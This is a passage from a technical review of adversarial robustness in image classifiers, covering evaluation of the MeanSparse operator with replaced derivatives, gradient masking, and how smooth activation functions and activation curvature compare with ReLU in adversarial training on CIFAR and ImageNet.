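RobustBench's best-known figures for MeanSparse come from both versions of Auto-PGD, run with a replacement for the operator's derivative. The attack leaves the forward pass unchanged and uses the replacement only in the backward pass. The simplest replacement is a derivative of 1, which treats the operator as the identity. The table gives RobustBench errors for two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network, all at ε = 8/255.

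| Network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Replaced derivative, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 26.29 | 24.72 | 26.90 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 28.93 | 27.92 | 31.06 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 57.33 | 55.22 | 57.75 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse lowers the error of three networks by 1.6, 1.0 and 2.1 points. With the replaced derivative, the error is 0.6, 2.1 and 0.4 points higher than the original networks'. The first network was the best on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. MeanSparse appeared to make it classify 157 more of the 10,000 images correctly, but with the replaced derivative it classified 61 fewer correctly than the original.

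The networks without MeanSparse were not tested with the same extra attack, since they have no operator whose derivative an attacker could replace. A stronger attack might raise their errors too, so the differences in the last column do not prove that MeanSparse does harm. However, on the CIFAR-100 network without MeanSparse, a newer attack called MALT raised the error only from 57.33% to 57.34%, or one more image. The evidence indicates that MeanSparse gives no gain on these three networks, and that AutoAttack underestimated the error of each network with MeanSparse by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

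The developers reported that error on ImageNet under AutoAttack fell from 40.44% to 40.36%. AutoAttack underestimated the error of each of the three CIFAR networks by far more than 0.08 points, so this drop is weak evidence that the operator helps on ImageNet.

MeanSparse is still used as a baseline. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares its method with several leaderboard networks, including an ImageNet ConvNeXt-L (a large convolutional network) with MeanSparse. To save computation, it leaves out FAB and cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40, which lowered the measured errors by about 0.5 points. It treats the comparison as fair because every network faced the same settings, but that holds only if the attack misses about the same share of mistakes on each network. If AutoAttack underestimates the error of the MeanSparse network, as it did on CIFAR, a method that comes out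 slightly behind this baseline may be better.

### Testing a design that changes the gradient

An activation function that changes the gradient needs at least one test that does not rely on that gradient, and the right test depends on the design. For MeanSparse, replacing one derivative was enough because the operator changes most values only slightly and the rest of the network is ordinary. For k-winners-take-all, nobody had a good replacement derivative, so the evaluators averaged over a region wider than the plateaus.

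Attack images made on another network can also test a defense, if the two networks are similar enough. For MeanSparse, the same network without the operator is an ideal source of these images because its weights are identical. RobustBench used this kind of test on the network with a differential-equation block. k-winners-take-all has no such matching network, because a ReLU network with the same architecture has to be trained separately and ends up with different weights.

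Gradient attacks can fail even on a network with no jumps or flat regions. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), the researchers put a small convolutional network in front of an existing classifier. The combined network was fully differentiable, yet it was surprisingly resistant to PGD and to the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, which was supposed to cope with gradient masking. The researchers attributed the resistance to gradient masking and presented evidence for it. A network with a smooth activation function therefore still needs to be tested for gradient masking.

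Sparta and element-wise activation scaling also alter a network's activations to make it more robust. Neither appears on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 leaderboards, so there is no AutoAttack result there to compare with the designers' own tests. Even an AutoAttack result would not settle whether a design that works directly on activations, as MeanSparse does, is robust.

The ReLU network in the comparison also needs to be attacked with a replacement derivative. When Xie and colleagues used a smooth replacement derivative in a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network, the error rose by 0.7 points. A researcher who replaces the derivative only for the new function may therefore underestimate ReLU's error by an amount similar to the smaller differences in the MeanSparse table.

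## Smooth activation functions compared with ReLU

Smooth activation functions avoid the sudden change in ReLU's slope at zero. Xie and colleagues argued in 2020 that the smoother gradient makes adversarial training work better. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with SiLU cut their network's error under attack by 9.3 points. In a later test with AutoAttack, GELU's advantage over ReLU was the same size. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger training attack, the gain from smooth activations is about one point at most.

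### The proposed mechanism

Adversarial training uses gradients twice on every batch, first to alter the images and then to update the weights. If an attack changes a unit's input from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient the attacker computed at the start included nothing from this unit. The slope of Parametric Softplus at α = 10 only goes from 0.475 to 0.525, so the starting gradient is still nearly right at the end. Weight updates with ReLU have the same problem, because changing the weights also moves units' inputs across zero.

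A one-step attack should be weakened most, because it computes the gradient only once and cannot correct the direction later. Xie and colleagues trained with such an attack to save computation. It started from a random point within ε = 4/255 of the original image and took one step of 4/255, so only half of the pixel values could reach the edge they were moving towards.

### Smoothing only the backward pass

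To test the mechanism, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 100 epochs, all with the same learning rates and weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero). In three of the networks, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of Parametric Softplus in some or all of the backward passes. They tested the networks against PGD-200 at ε = 4/255.

| Forward pass | Gradient for the training attack | Gradient for the weight update | Clean error (%) | Error under PGD-200 (%) |
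|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | ReLU | 31.2 | 67.0 |
| ReLU | Smooth | ReLU | 31.7 | 65.5 |
| ReLU | ReLU | Smooth | 30.6 | 64.2 |
| ReLU | Smooth | Smooth | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| Parametric Softplus | Smooth | Smooth | about 31 | 61.3 |
| SiLU | Smooth | Smooth | 30.3 | 57.7 |

Smoothing the training attack alone lowered the error under attack by 1.5 points and raised the clean error by 0.5, which is the usual effect of harder training images. Smoothing the weight update alone lowered both errors and reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. In training without an attack, a smoothed update also lowered clean error, from 23.2% to 23.0%.

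The first four networks in the table all use ReLU after training, so the test attack passes through the same activation function in each, and the differences in error must come from training. This experiment is the best evidence for the mechanism, but smoother backward passes account for only 3.9 of the 9.3 points between ReLU and SiLU. Using Parametric Softplus in the forward pass as well accounts for another 1.8. The other 3.6 points separate SiLU from Parametric Softplus. Both functions are smooth, so something else about SiLU's shape must matter. One candidate is activation curvature, which earlier studies had not examined systematically, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

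### Testing smoothness against other explanations

SiLU, GELU and ELU differ from ReLU in a second way, because they give a nonzero output for negative inputs. To check whether this explains the gain, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input:

$$\mathrm{SmoothReLU}(x)=\begin{cases}x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x+1) & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

SmoothReLU's slope is $\alpha x/(1+\alpha x)$ for positive inputs, so it rises from 0 without a jump. The network learns one α per layer, starting at 400, where the slope already reaches 0.8 at an input of 0.01. SmoothReLU is therefore almost identical to ReLU at the start of training, but its error under attack was 59.7%, 7.3 points below ReLU's. Its clean error was 30.6%.

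In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) in effect ran the converse test, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They used parametric ReLU, which has a learned slope for negative inputs but keeps the kink at zero. Its error under PGD-10 was 69.6%, against 69.4% for ReLU. Together, the two results suggest that changing the response to negative inputs has little effect on robust error by itself.

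Xie and colleagues also varied the size of the kink with ELU, which is smooth only at α = 1. CELU, a variant, uses $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$ for negative inputs, so its slope at zero is 1 for every α. The table gives the error under PGD-200.

| α | ELU (%) | CELU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| 1.2 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| 1.4 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| 1.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| 1.8 | 65.1 | 59.1 |
| 2.0 | 66.8 | 59.4 |

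At α = 2, ELU's slope jumps by 1 at zero, as much as ReLU's does, and its error is within 0.2 points of ReLU's. CELU's slope has no jump, and its error hardly changes. ELU and CELU both level off at −α for very negative inputs, so their output ranges cannot explain the difference in error, but their slopes can, at least in part. ELU with α = 2 is also twice as steep just below zero as above it, so it amplifies small changes there. This steepness grows together with the jump, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

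### The gap under AutoAttack

All of these ImageNet figures come from PGD with one loss function. Xie and colleagues ran some of the standard sanity checks, including the step sweep described in the section on PGD. Doubling the budget to 8/255 raised the error by more than 25 points, and a budget of 16/255 raised it to 100%. But they ran these checks only on the SiLU network, and none used a second loss or a gradient-free attack. If PGD missed more adversarial examples on the SiLU network than on the ReLU one, the true gap between the networks is smaller than the measured one.

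In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested whether transformers, a different kind of network, resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Transformers normally use GELU, so the team trained one ResNet-50 with ReLU and one with GELU, using the same one-step training attack and almost the same recipe as Xie and colleagues (Cihang Xie worked on both studies). The table shows top-1 error on the ImageNet validation images at ε = 4/255.

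| Test | ReLU (%) | GELU (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 33.23 | 32.62 | 0.61 |
| PGD-5 | 61.30 | 55.99 | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 65.81 | 59.02 | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 67.53 | 59.72 | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 67.74 | 59.73 | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 73.59 | 64.49 | 9.10 |

The GELU network's advantage over the ReLU network grows as the attack gets stronger, whereas the advantages of k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse disappeared under better attacks. Going from 10 to 100 PGD steps raised top-1 error by 1.9 points for ReLU and 0.7 for GELU, so short runs underestimate the error of both networks, and ReLU's by more. This fits the idea that ReLU's gradient is also less useful to the attacker.

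Bai and colleagues did not test SiLU. AutoAttack found 4.8 points more error than PGD-100 on the GELU network, so the SiLU network's true error is probably several points above 57.7%. The transformer's AutoAttack error was 64.50%, practically the same as the GELU ResNet-50's, so in this comparison the choice of activation function accounted for all of the transformer's apparent lead.

### How much depends on the weak training attack

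If ReLU's main disadvantage is a poor one-step training attack, a stronger attack should remove much of it. Xie and colleagues tested this by training with a two-step attack. The ReLU network's error under attack fell by only 0.6 points, to 66.4%, and its clean error rose by 0.1 points. They also doubled training to 200 epochs, which lowered clean error by 2.6 points but raised error under attack by 1.8 points. They concluded that extra training effort cannot easily make up for ReLU's disadvantage.

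Two steps are still very few, however, and other work suggests that ReLU benefits a lot from better training. Peng and colleagues report a ReLU ResNet-50 trained with the standard multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues. Its error under AutoAttack is 65.04%, which is 8.6 points lower than that of the one-step ReLU network of Bai and colleagues and only 0.6 points higher than that of their one-step GELU network. The two studies used different training recipes, and the multi-step network's clean error is 2.9 points higher than the one-step ReLU network's, so some of its robustness may reflect a trade-off with clean accuracy. Even so, a ReLU network of this size can be much more robust than one-step training suggests.

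Measuring the effect of a smooth activation function properly would require comparing it directly with ReLU under multi-step training on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues come close, but their SiLU network also had three layout changes. Together, these changes and SiLU lowered the AutoAttack error of the multi-step ReLU network by 9.2 points, to 55.86%. In a separate series with fast one-step training, they added the changes one at a time, and SiLU accounted for 3.2 of the total 9.1-point reduction in PGD-10 error. If its share were the same under multi-step training, SiLU would lower the error by roughly three points, but this is a guess, since the share could easily differ.

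Even with one-step training, the gain from a smooth activation function varies with the rest of the recipe. When Peng and colleagues changed only the activation function, SiLU lowered the PGD-10 error from 69.4% to 65.9%, and GELU lowered it to 66.9%. That 2.5-point gain for GELU is smaller than the 6.8 points Bai and colleagues measured under an attack of the same length. Peng's fast recipe left the ReLU network with a clean error of 44%, about 11 points higher than in Bai's study, so Peng's networks were probably less fully trained. Random variation between runs cannot explain gains of this size, because the ReLU baseline's error had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points over repeated training and testing.

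### Results on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18s with a single attack step of 8/255 and measuring error under AutoAttack. Softplus lowered this error by 2.3 points compared with ReLU, GELU lowered it by 0.7, and SmoothReLU also did better than ReLU. But SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, was clearly worse than ReLU, and so was ELU. Their error was also higher on the training images, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so these networks had learned the training set less well than the ReLU network rather than overfitting it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that smoother gradients make weight updates better. Xie and colleagues pointed to the sensitivity of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to its settings and left the search for better ones to future work.

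Other research supports that explanation, at least for ELU. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-18s with ten-step PGD and found that ELU, CELU, SELU (a scaled ELU) and tanh did much worse with the weight decay that suited ReLU. It used a tenth of that weight decay for those four, but none of them beat ReLU. Under PGD-10 with five restarts, the errors were 45.7% for Softplus, 46.4% for ReLU, 47.8% for GELU and 47.9% for ELU.

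On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, Pang and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with Softplus lowered the AutoAttack error from 47.81% to 47.30% but raised the PGD-10 error by 0.16 points. Changing only the weight decay of the ReLU network, within the range that published defences had used, moved its AutoAttack error between 47.81% and 53.57%. That range is more than ten times the gain from Softplus, so a difference in weight decay between two papers could hide the gain. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with TRADES, Softplus was 0.1 points better in one setting and 0.4 worse in another. They concluded that smooth functions help small networks more than large ones.

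Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, traced part of the sensitivity to batch normalisation, which standardises a channel's values, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. They found that smooth functions work well in adversarial training only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift. A likely reason is that ReLU has the same shape at every scale, whereas a smooth function does not. SiLU bends clearly between inputs of −2 and 2, where it gives −0.24 and 1.76, but is almost straight between −0.1 and 0.1, where it gives −0.048 and 0.052. If weight decay shrinks the scale, a SiLU network therefore becomes closer to linear, while a ReLU network stays as nonlinear as before. Huang and colleagues kept ReLU in their final design.

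Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the most careful comparison on CIFAR-10, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WideResNet-28-10s with ten attack steps of size 2/255 and stopped when error on separate validation images was lowest. They tested the networks with Auto-PGD, using two losses with five restarts each, then with a 200-step attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with ten restarts. On two published networks, the error measured this way was within 0.06 percentage points of AutoAttack's. They also trained a second set of networks with 500,000 extra images.

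| Function | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) | Clean error, extra images (%) | Error under attack, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.15 | 49.20 | 9.07 | 41.59 |
| Leaky ReLU | 14.79 | 49.00 | 9.23 | 41.45 |
| SiLU | 14.40 | 48.60 | 8.97 | 40.46 |
| GELU | 14.33 | 49.34 | 8.91 | 40.63 |
| Softplus | 16.41 | 49.39 | 10.13 | 42.17 |
| ELU | 18.13 | 50.80 | 10.87 | 43.52 |

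SiLU is the only smooth function that beats ReLU in both settings. It gains 1.13 points with the extra images. Without them, it gains 0.6 according to these figures, although Gowal and colleagues give 0.8 in their discussion. GELU helps only with the extra images, and Softplus and ELU do worse than ReLU in both settings. Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

The ReLU figures are averages over ten training runs, which varied by ±0.23 points without the extra images and ±0.25 with them. For each other function, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and reported the one with the lower validation error, which gives the alternatives a small advantage, probably around 0.1 points. SiLU's gain of 0.6 points is therefore suggestive, and its gain of 1.13 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

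### A study that preferred ReLU

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU with ten other functions, seven of them smooth, on a modified ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice. The researchers trained on images from a seven-step PGD attack and images with random noise. They measured error under attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method at 8/255, and also added random noise to the test images. The table shows that error for five of the functions under three training set-ups. The first two used 200 epochs, and the third used 100 epochs with a 14-step training attack.

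| Function | Fixed learning rate (%) | Decaying learning rate (%) | 14-step training attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32.04 | 49.33 | 45.06 |
| Softplus | 50.28 | 41.14 | 50.81 |
| CELU | 57.98 | 42.36 | 36.14 |
| SiLU | 61.15 | 54.55 | 59.23 |
| GELU | 61.75 | 62.46 | 53.27 |

With a fixed learning rate, ReLU's error is 29 points lower than SiLU's, a far larger gap than any other study has found in either direction. With a decaying rate, ReLU's error rises from 32.04% to 49.33%, higher than that of Softplus or CELU. Dang and colleagues also report earlier ReLU runs, apparently with the same settings, whose errors were 34.59% and 44.05%. If the settings were the same, repeating the experiment can change the error by 2.6 or 5.3 points.

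The test attack is the larger problem. A one-step attack is a poor measure of robust error, and it probably underestimates ReLU's error in particular, because it relies on a single ReLU gradient. The noise weakens the test further. Its standard deviation is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, about three times the attack's budget, and the attacker ignores it when computing the perturbation. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a ReLU network across ten separate data holders and reported an error of 34% on clean images, 48% under the one-step attack and 23% under PGD. The PGD error is lower than the other two, so either the PGD attack failed or the figures count different sets of images.

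SiLU and GELU did worse than ReLU in every set-up that Dang and colleagues tried, so these functions may really have trained badly there. The study's initial learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate used by both Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues. But the study cannot show which network has the lowest robust error.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons. A negative number means that the smooth function had a lower error under attack than ReLU.

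| Study | Data and network | Steps in training attack | Test attack | Function | Change from ReLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | PGD-200 | SiLU | −9.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | AutoAttack | GELU | −9.1 |
| Peng and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1, fast recipe | PGD-10 | SiLU | −3.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | AutoAttack | Softplus | −2.3 |
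| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | PGD-10, 5 restarts | Softplus | −0.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 10 | AutoAttack | Softplus | −0.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | Auto-PGD and a multi-target attack | SiLU | −0.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and extra images, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | Auto-PGD and a multi-target attack | SiLU | −1.1 |
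| Dang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7 | One step, with noise | SiLU | +29.1 |

The large gains all come from ImageNet with a one-step training attack, and the small ones from CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack, so we cannot tell from the table how much the dataset and the training attack each contribute. The closest to a controlled comparison is Softplus on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which gained 2.3 points with a one-step training attack and 0.7 with a ten-step one, though the test attacks also differed.

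Gowal and colleagues trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different lengths. Error under attack was 66.52% after one-step training, 52.25% after two-step, 49.20% after ten-step and 48.69% after 16-step. The one-step network also had a clean error of 29.7%, about twice the ten-step network's, so its training had probably gone wrong. Still, a researcher who uses ReLU on CIFAR-10 would gain far more from a second attack step in training than from any activation function in the table. Smooth functions look most useful when researchers have the compute for only one step, which is often the case on ImageNet.

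The amount of data may also matter. With the same training attack, adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 roughly doubled SiLU's gain over ReLU and moved GELU from slightly worse than ReLU to about one point better. ImageNet is larger still, so some of the smooth functions' advantage there could persist under a stronger training attack.

The tuning in most of these studies probably favours ReLU, since researchers tend to start from settings that earlier work chose for ReLU networks. Xie and colleagues used such settings for every function on ImageNet, and the smooth functions still did better, so favourable tuning does not explain their lead. On CIFAR-10, starting from ReLU settings makes a tie or a small loss for the smooth functions harder to interpret, because a different weight decay or learning rate might have changed the order.

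## Activation curvature and robust overfitting

Activation curvature, the largest absolute value of a function's second derivative, may explain why SiLU did better than Parametric Softplus on ImageNet. Some researchers favour low curvature because it reduces overfitting, while others favour moderate curvature because it gave the lowest test error in their experiments.

### Computing activation curvature

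The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. Differentiating the slope of SiLU gives

$$\mathrm{SiLU}''(x)=\sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x))\,\big[\,2+x\,(1-2\sigma(x))\,\big]$$

The second derivative is largest at $x=0$, where it equals ¼ × 2 = 0.5. For GELU the second derivative is $\varphi(x)(2-x^2)$, which peaks at $2\varphi(0)\approx 0.80$. The table gives the peak value for other functions. Mish is $x\tanh(\log(1+e^x))$ and LiSHT is $x\tanh(x)$.

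| Function | Activation curvature |
|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.25 |
| SiLU | 0.5 |
| Mish | at least 0.64, its value at zero |
| GELU | 0.80 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 1 |
| LiSHT | 2 |
| Parametric Softplus | α/4, so 2.5 at α = 10 |
| Parametric SiLU, $x\,\sigma(\alpha x)$ | α/2 |
| ReLU | unbounded, since the slope jumps |

The slope of every function here except LiSHT rises from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so a function with a higher peak in its second derivative bends over a narrower input range. The slope of Softplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an input range of 4.4, compared with 0.16 for Parametric Softplus with a curvature of 7.

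### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced test error under PGD-10 to 43.2% just after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100 of 200. Test error then rose to 51.4% by the end, while error under attack on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, including SVHN.

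| Dataset | ε | Lowest test error under attack (%) | Error at the end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the copy of the network that did best on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues reached 46.9% error on a ResNet-18, close to the 46.7% they would have reached by choosing on the test set. Other remedies did worse when training ran to the end. The best setting of weight decay gave 55.2%, masking a random square of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Adding 500,000 extra images gave 47.1% on average, but the error varied widely from one epoch to the next, and the best epoch reached 40.2%.

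Early stopping also removed what had looked like a clear advantage of TRADES over standard adversarial training. TRADES had reported 43.4% error under a 20-step attack, and Rice and colleagues got 42.3% under the same attack by stopping standard adversarial training early.

The cause of robust overfitting is still in dispute. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two possible causes, sharp loss landscapes and memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes it to the training objective, in which the attacker maximises a surrogate for classification error, such as cross-entropy. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker instead maximised the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeded the correct class's.

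The choice of epoch can matter more than the choice of activation function. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' network got worse by 8.2 points after its best epoch, while replacing ReLU gained at most about one point in the comparisons that used ten-step training.

### Low curvature and the gap between training and test error

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s with five activation functions for 200 epochs, using a ten-step attack. They tested the networks using PGD-20 with five restarts at ε = 8/255, and held out a tenth of the training images for early stopping. The table shows error under attack on CIFAR-10.

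| Function | Training error (%) | Test error, last epoch (%) | Gap (points) | Test error, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 7.73 | 52.79 | 45.06 | 49.69 |
| ReLU | 17.54 | 50.75 | 33.21 | 48.94 |
| GELU | 34.55 | 50.69 | 16.14 | 49.85 |
| Mish | 43.00 | 50.82 | 7.82 | 50.38 |
| SiLU | 43.85 | 51.09 | 7.24 | 50.59 |

The gap between training and test error is far smaller for the low-curvature functions, and so is robust overfitting. Test error rose by 0.5 points for SiLU, 1.8 for ReLU and 3.1 for LiSHT from the early-stopped network to the last epoch. But the gap shrank because training error went up, and SiLU's test error is higher than ReLU's, by 0.3 points at the last epoch and 1.7 points with early stopping.

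On CIFAR-100, SiLU's error under attack at the last epoch was 75.71%, 5.5 points lower than ReLU's 81.19%. With early stopping, the errors were nearly equal, at 74.18% for SiLU and 74.09% for ReLU. Low curvature therefore had roughly the same effect as early stopping, and using it with early stopping gave almost no further benefit in error under attack. SiLU's clean error was still 1.1 points lower than ReLU's.

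Singla and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect low curvature to help. Take a two-layer network with score $f(x)=w_2^{\top}\sigma(W_1x)$, where σ is now any activation function. The matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x^2 f = W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(w_2\odot\sigma''(W_1x)\big)\,W_1$$

so σ″ enters it directly. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, $g$ the gradient of the score, and $c$ the distance of the score from the value at which the predicted class changes. If the score is close to quadratic near the image, the smallest change that causes a mistake, measured by its Euclidean length, is at least

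$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With $\|g\|=c=1$, this bound is close to 1 when ν is tiny and falls to 0.5 when ν is 4, because a score that bends upwards reaches the decision boundary at a smaller perturbation. Singla and colleagues offer this as intuition, since the bound holds the gradient and the margin fixed while training changes both.

Their own experiment with parametric SiLU, which varied only α, shows how much that matters. These are the CIFAR-10 errors at the last epoch.

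| α | Curvature | Training error under attack (%) | Test error under attack (%) | Gap (points) | Clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 53.00 | 54.76 | 1.76 | 26.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43.85 | 51.09 | 7.24 | 19.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 30.35 | 50.40 | 20.05 | 16.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.00 | 50.08 | 33.08 | 15.52 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.80 | 49.37 | 38.57 | 16.43 |

Test error is training error plus the gap. From the first row to the last, the gap widens by 36.8 points but training error falls by 42.2, so test error falls by 5.4. The network with the largest gap has the lowest test error under attack. With early stopping, it also beat ReLU by 0.33 points under attack and 1.24 on clean images. The paper's title is accurate, but if the goal is the lowest test error, this table supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

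An activation function does not have to be smooth to reduce the gap. Leaky ReLU has slope $k$ for negative inputs and a kink at zero, and Singla and colleagues treated the size of the kink, $1-k$, as its approximate curvature. Shrinking the kink from 1.2 to 0.5 cut the gap from 37.7 points to 4.0, while test error stayed between 50.4% and 51.8%. The advantage of low curvature shrank in wider networks. A WideResNet with SiLU and a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but the widest ReLU networks did as well as the best SiLU ones.

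### Letting the network learn its curvature

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, made the shape trainable. Their function, PSSiLU, is

$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,(\sigma(\alpha x)-\beta)}{1-\beta}$$

In PSSiLU, α controls the sharpness of the bend and β the slope for negative inputs. The whole network shares one α and one β, so the function adds two parameters to a WideResNet-28-10. With six million extra training images from a generative model, PSSiLU lowered the error under AutoAttack from ReLU's 40.73% to 38.04%.

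RobustBench lists the same network at 38.45% error, or 61.55% accuracy, compared with 61.96% accuracy in the paper. The paper's test used a slightly smaller budget of 0.031. If error rises steadily with the budget, that accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.4-point difference.

The gain over ReLU is less certain without the extra images. Dai and colleagues published a revised version in 2022, and its results on the original CIFAR-10 training set differ greatly from those in the 2021 version.

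| Function | Original images, 2021 (%) | Original images, 2022 (%) | With generated images, both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 54.02 | 48.05 | 40.73 |
| SiLU | 52.49 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| Parametric Softplus | 53.32 | 47.26 | 39.06 |
| Parametric SiLU | 52.97 | 48.08 | 39.63 |
| PSSiLU | 51.74 | 48.53 | 38.04 |

ReLU's error fell by 6 points between the 2021 and 2022 versions, and PSSiLU went from 2.3 points better than ReLU to 0.5 points worse. The text of the 2022 version still gives the old gain of 2.28 points. The learning-rate schedule may have caused the change, since the 2021 version used a smooth decay and the 2022 version describes stepwise cuts for another of its experiments. Either way, the training recipe changed ReLU's error by more than twice PSSiLU's original gain.

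The 2.69-point figure is even less reliable because, in the 2021 experiments, Dai and colleagues trained each of these networks once and picked the best epoch using the test images. They also found that training drove β to about zero, which turns PSSiLU into parametric SiLU. Yet PSSiLU had 1.6 points less error than parametric SiLU on this network and 3.0 points less on a ResNet-18. Since the two functions end up with the same form, part of the gain must come from the path that training took or from chance.

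The 2022 version has stronger evidence about curvature. Dai and colleagues fixed α at values between 1 and 100, trained ResNet-18s with a ten-step attack, and averaged three trials. Error under AutoAttack was about 56% with Softplus, about 52.5% with SiLU and about 52% with ReLU. Sharper versions of Softplus and SiLU reduced it to below 51%, but it rose again at very large α. The best curvature was higher than SiLU's and lower than ReLU's.

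### The case for moderate curvature

RCR-AF, an activation function from 2025, led to the most specific claim about the best curvature. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, define it as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{-\alpha x}\right)+x$$

which is Parametric Softplus in another form. They also clip its input to between −γ/α and γ/α, with γ fixed at about 66.7. They argued that raising α lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and should therefore improve generalisation.

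On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RCR-AF did best at α = 36, a curvature of 9. Its error under AutoAttack was 48.04%, against 50.18% for ReLU and 50.64% for GELU. The paper gives SiLU's error as 52.55% in the text and 50.64% in a figure caption. The results for the other activations are each the best of three runs, while RCR-AF had one run at each α and the paper highlights the best of them. Clipping makes the result harder to interpret, because at α = 36 no unit can output more than about 1.85, so the experiment changes both the curvature and the maximum output.

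Yunrui Yu, Hang Su and Jun Zhu dropped the clipping and the complexity argument in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, published in March 2026. They built a family of functions by repeatedly taking the derivative of the current function and multiplying it by $x$. Parametric Softplus has derivative $\sigma(\alpha x)$, so the first step gives parametric SiLU, and the second gives a more complicated function. Their curvatures are $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, respectively.

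Yu, Su and Zhu trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with every whole-number α from 1 to 50 for each of the three forms, 150 networks in all, and tested them with AutoAttack. At the same α, the three forms had quite different errors. When they plotted error against curvature instead, the three curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of 15. Error fell as curvature rose to 4, was lowest between 4 and 10, and then rose. They found the same range with three adversarial training methods, on CIFAR-100, and on a WideResNet-28-10.

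This table compares their best settings with standard functions on the ResNet-18.

| Function | Curvature given in the study | Clean error (%) | Error under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | unbounded | 14.77 | 48.63 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 15.12 | 48.31 |
| Mish | 0.362 | 17.37 | 51.25 |
| SiLU (Swish) | 0.5 | 17.47 | 51.92 |
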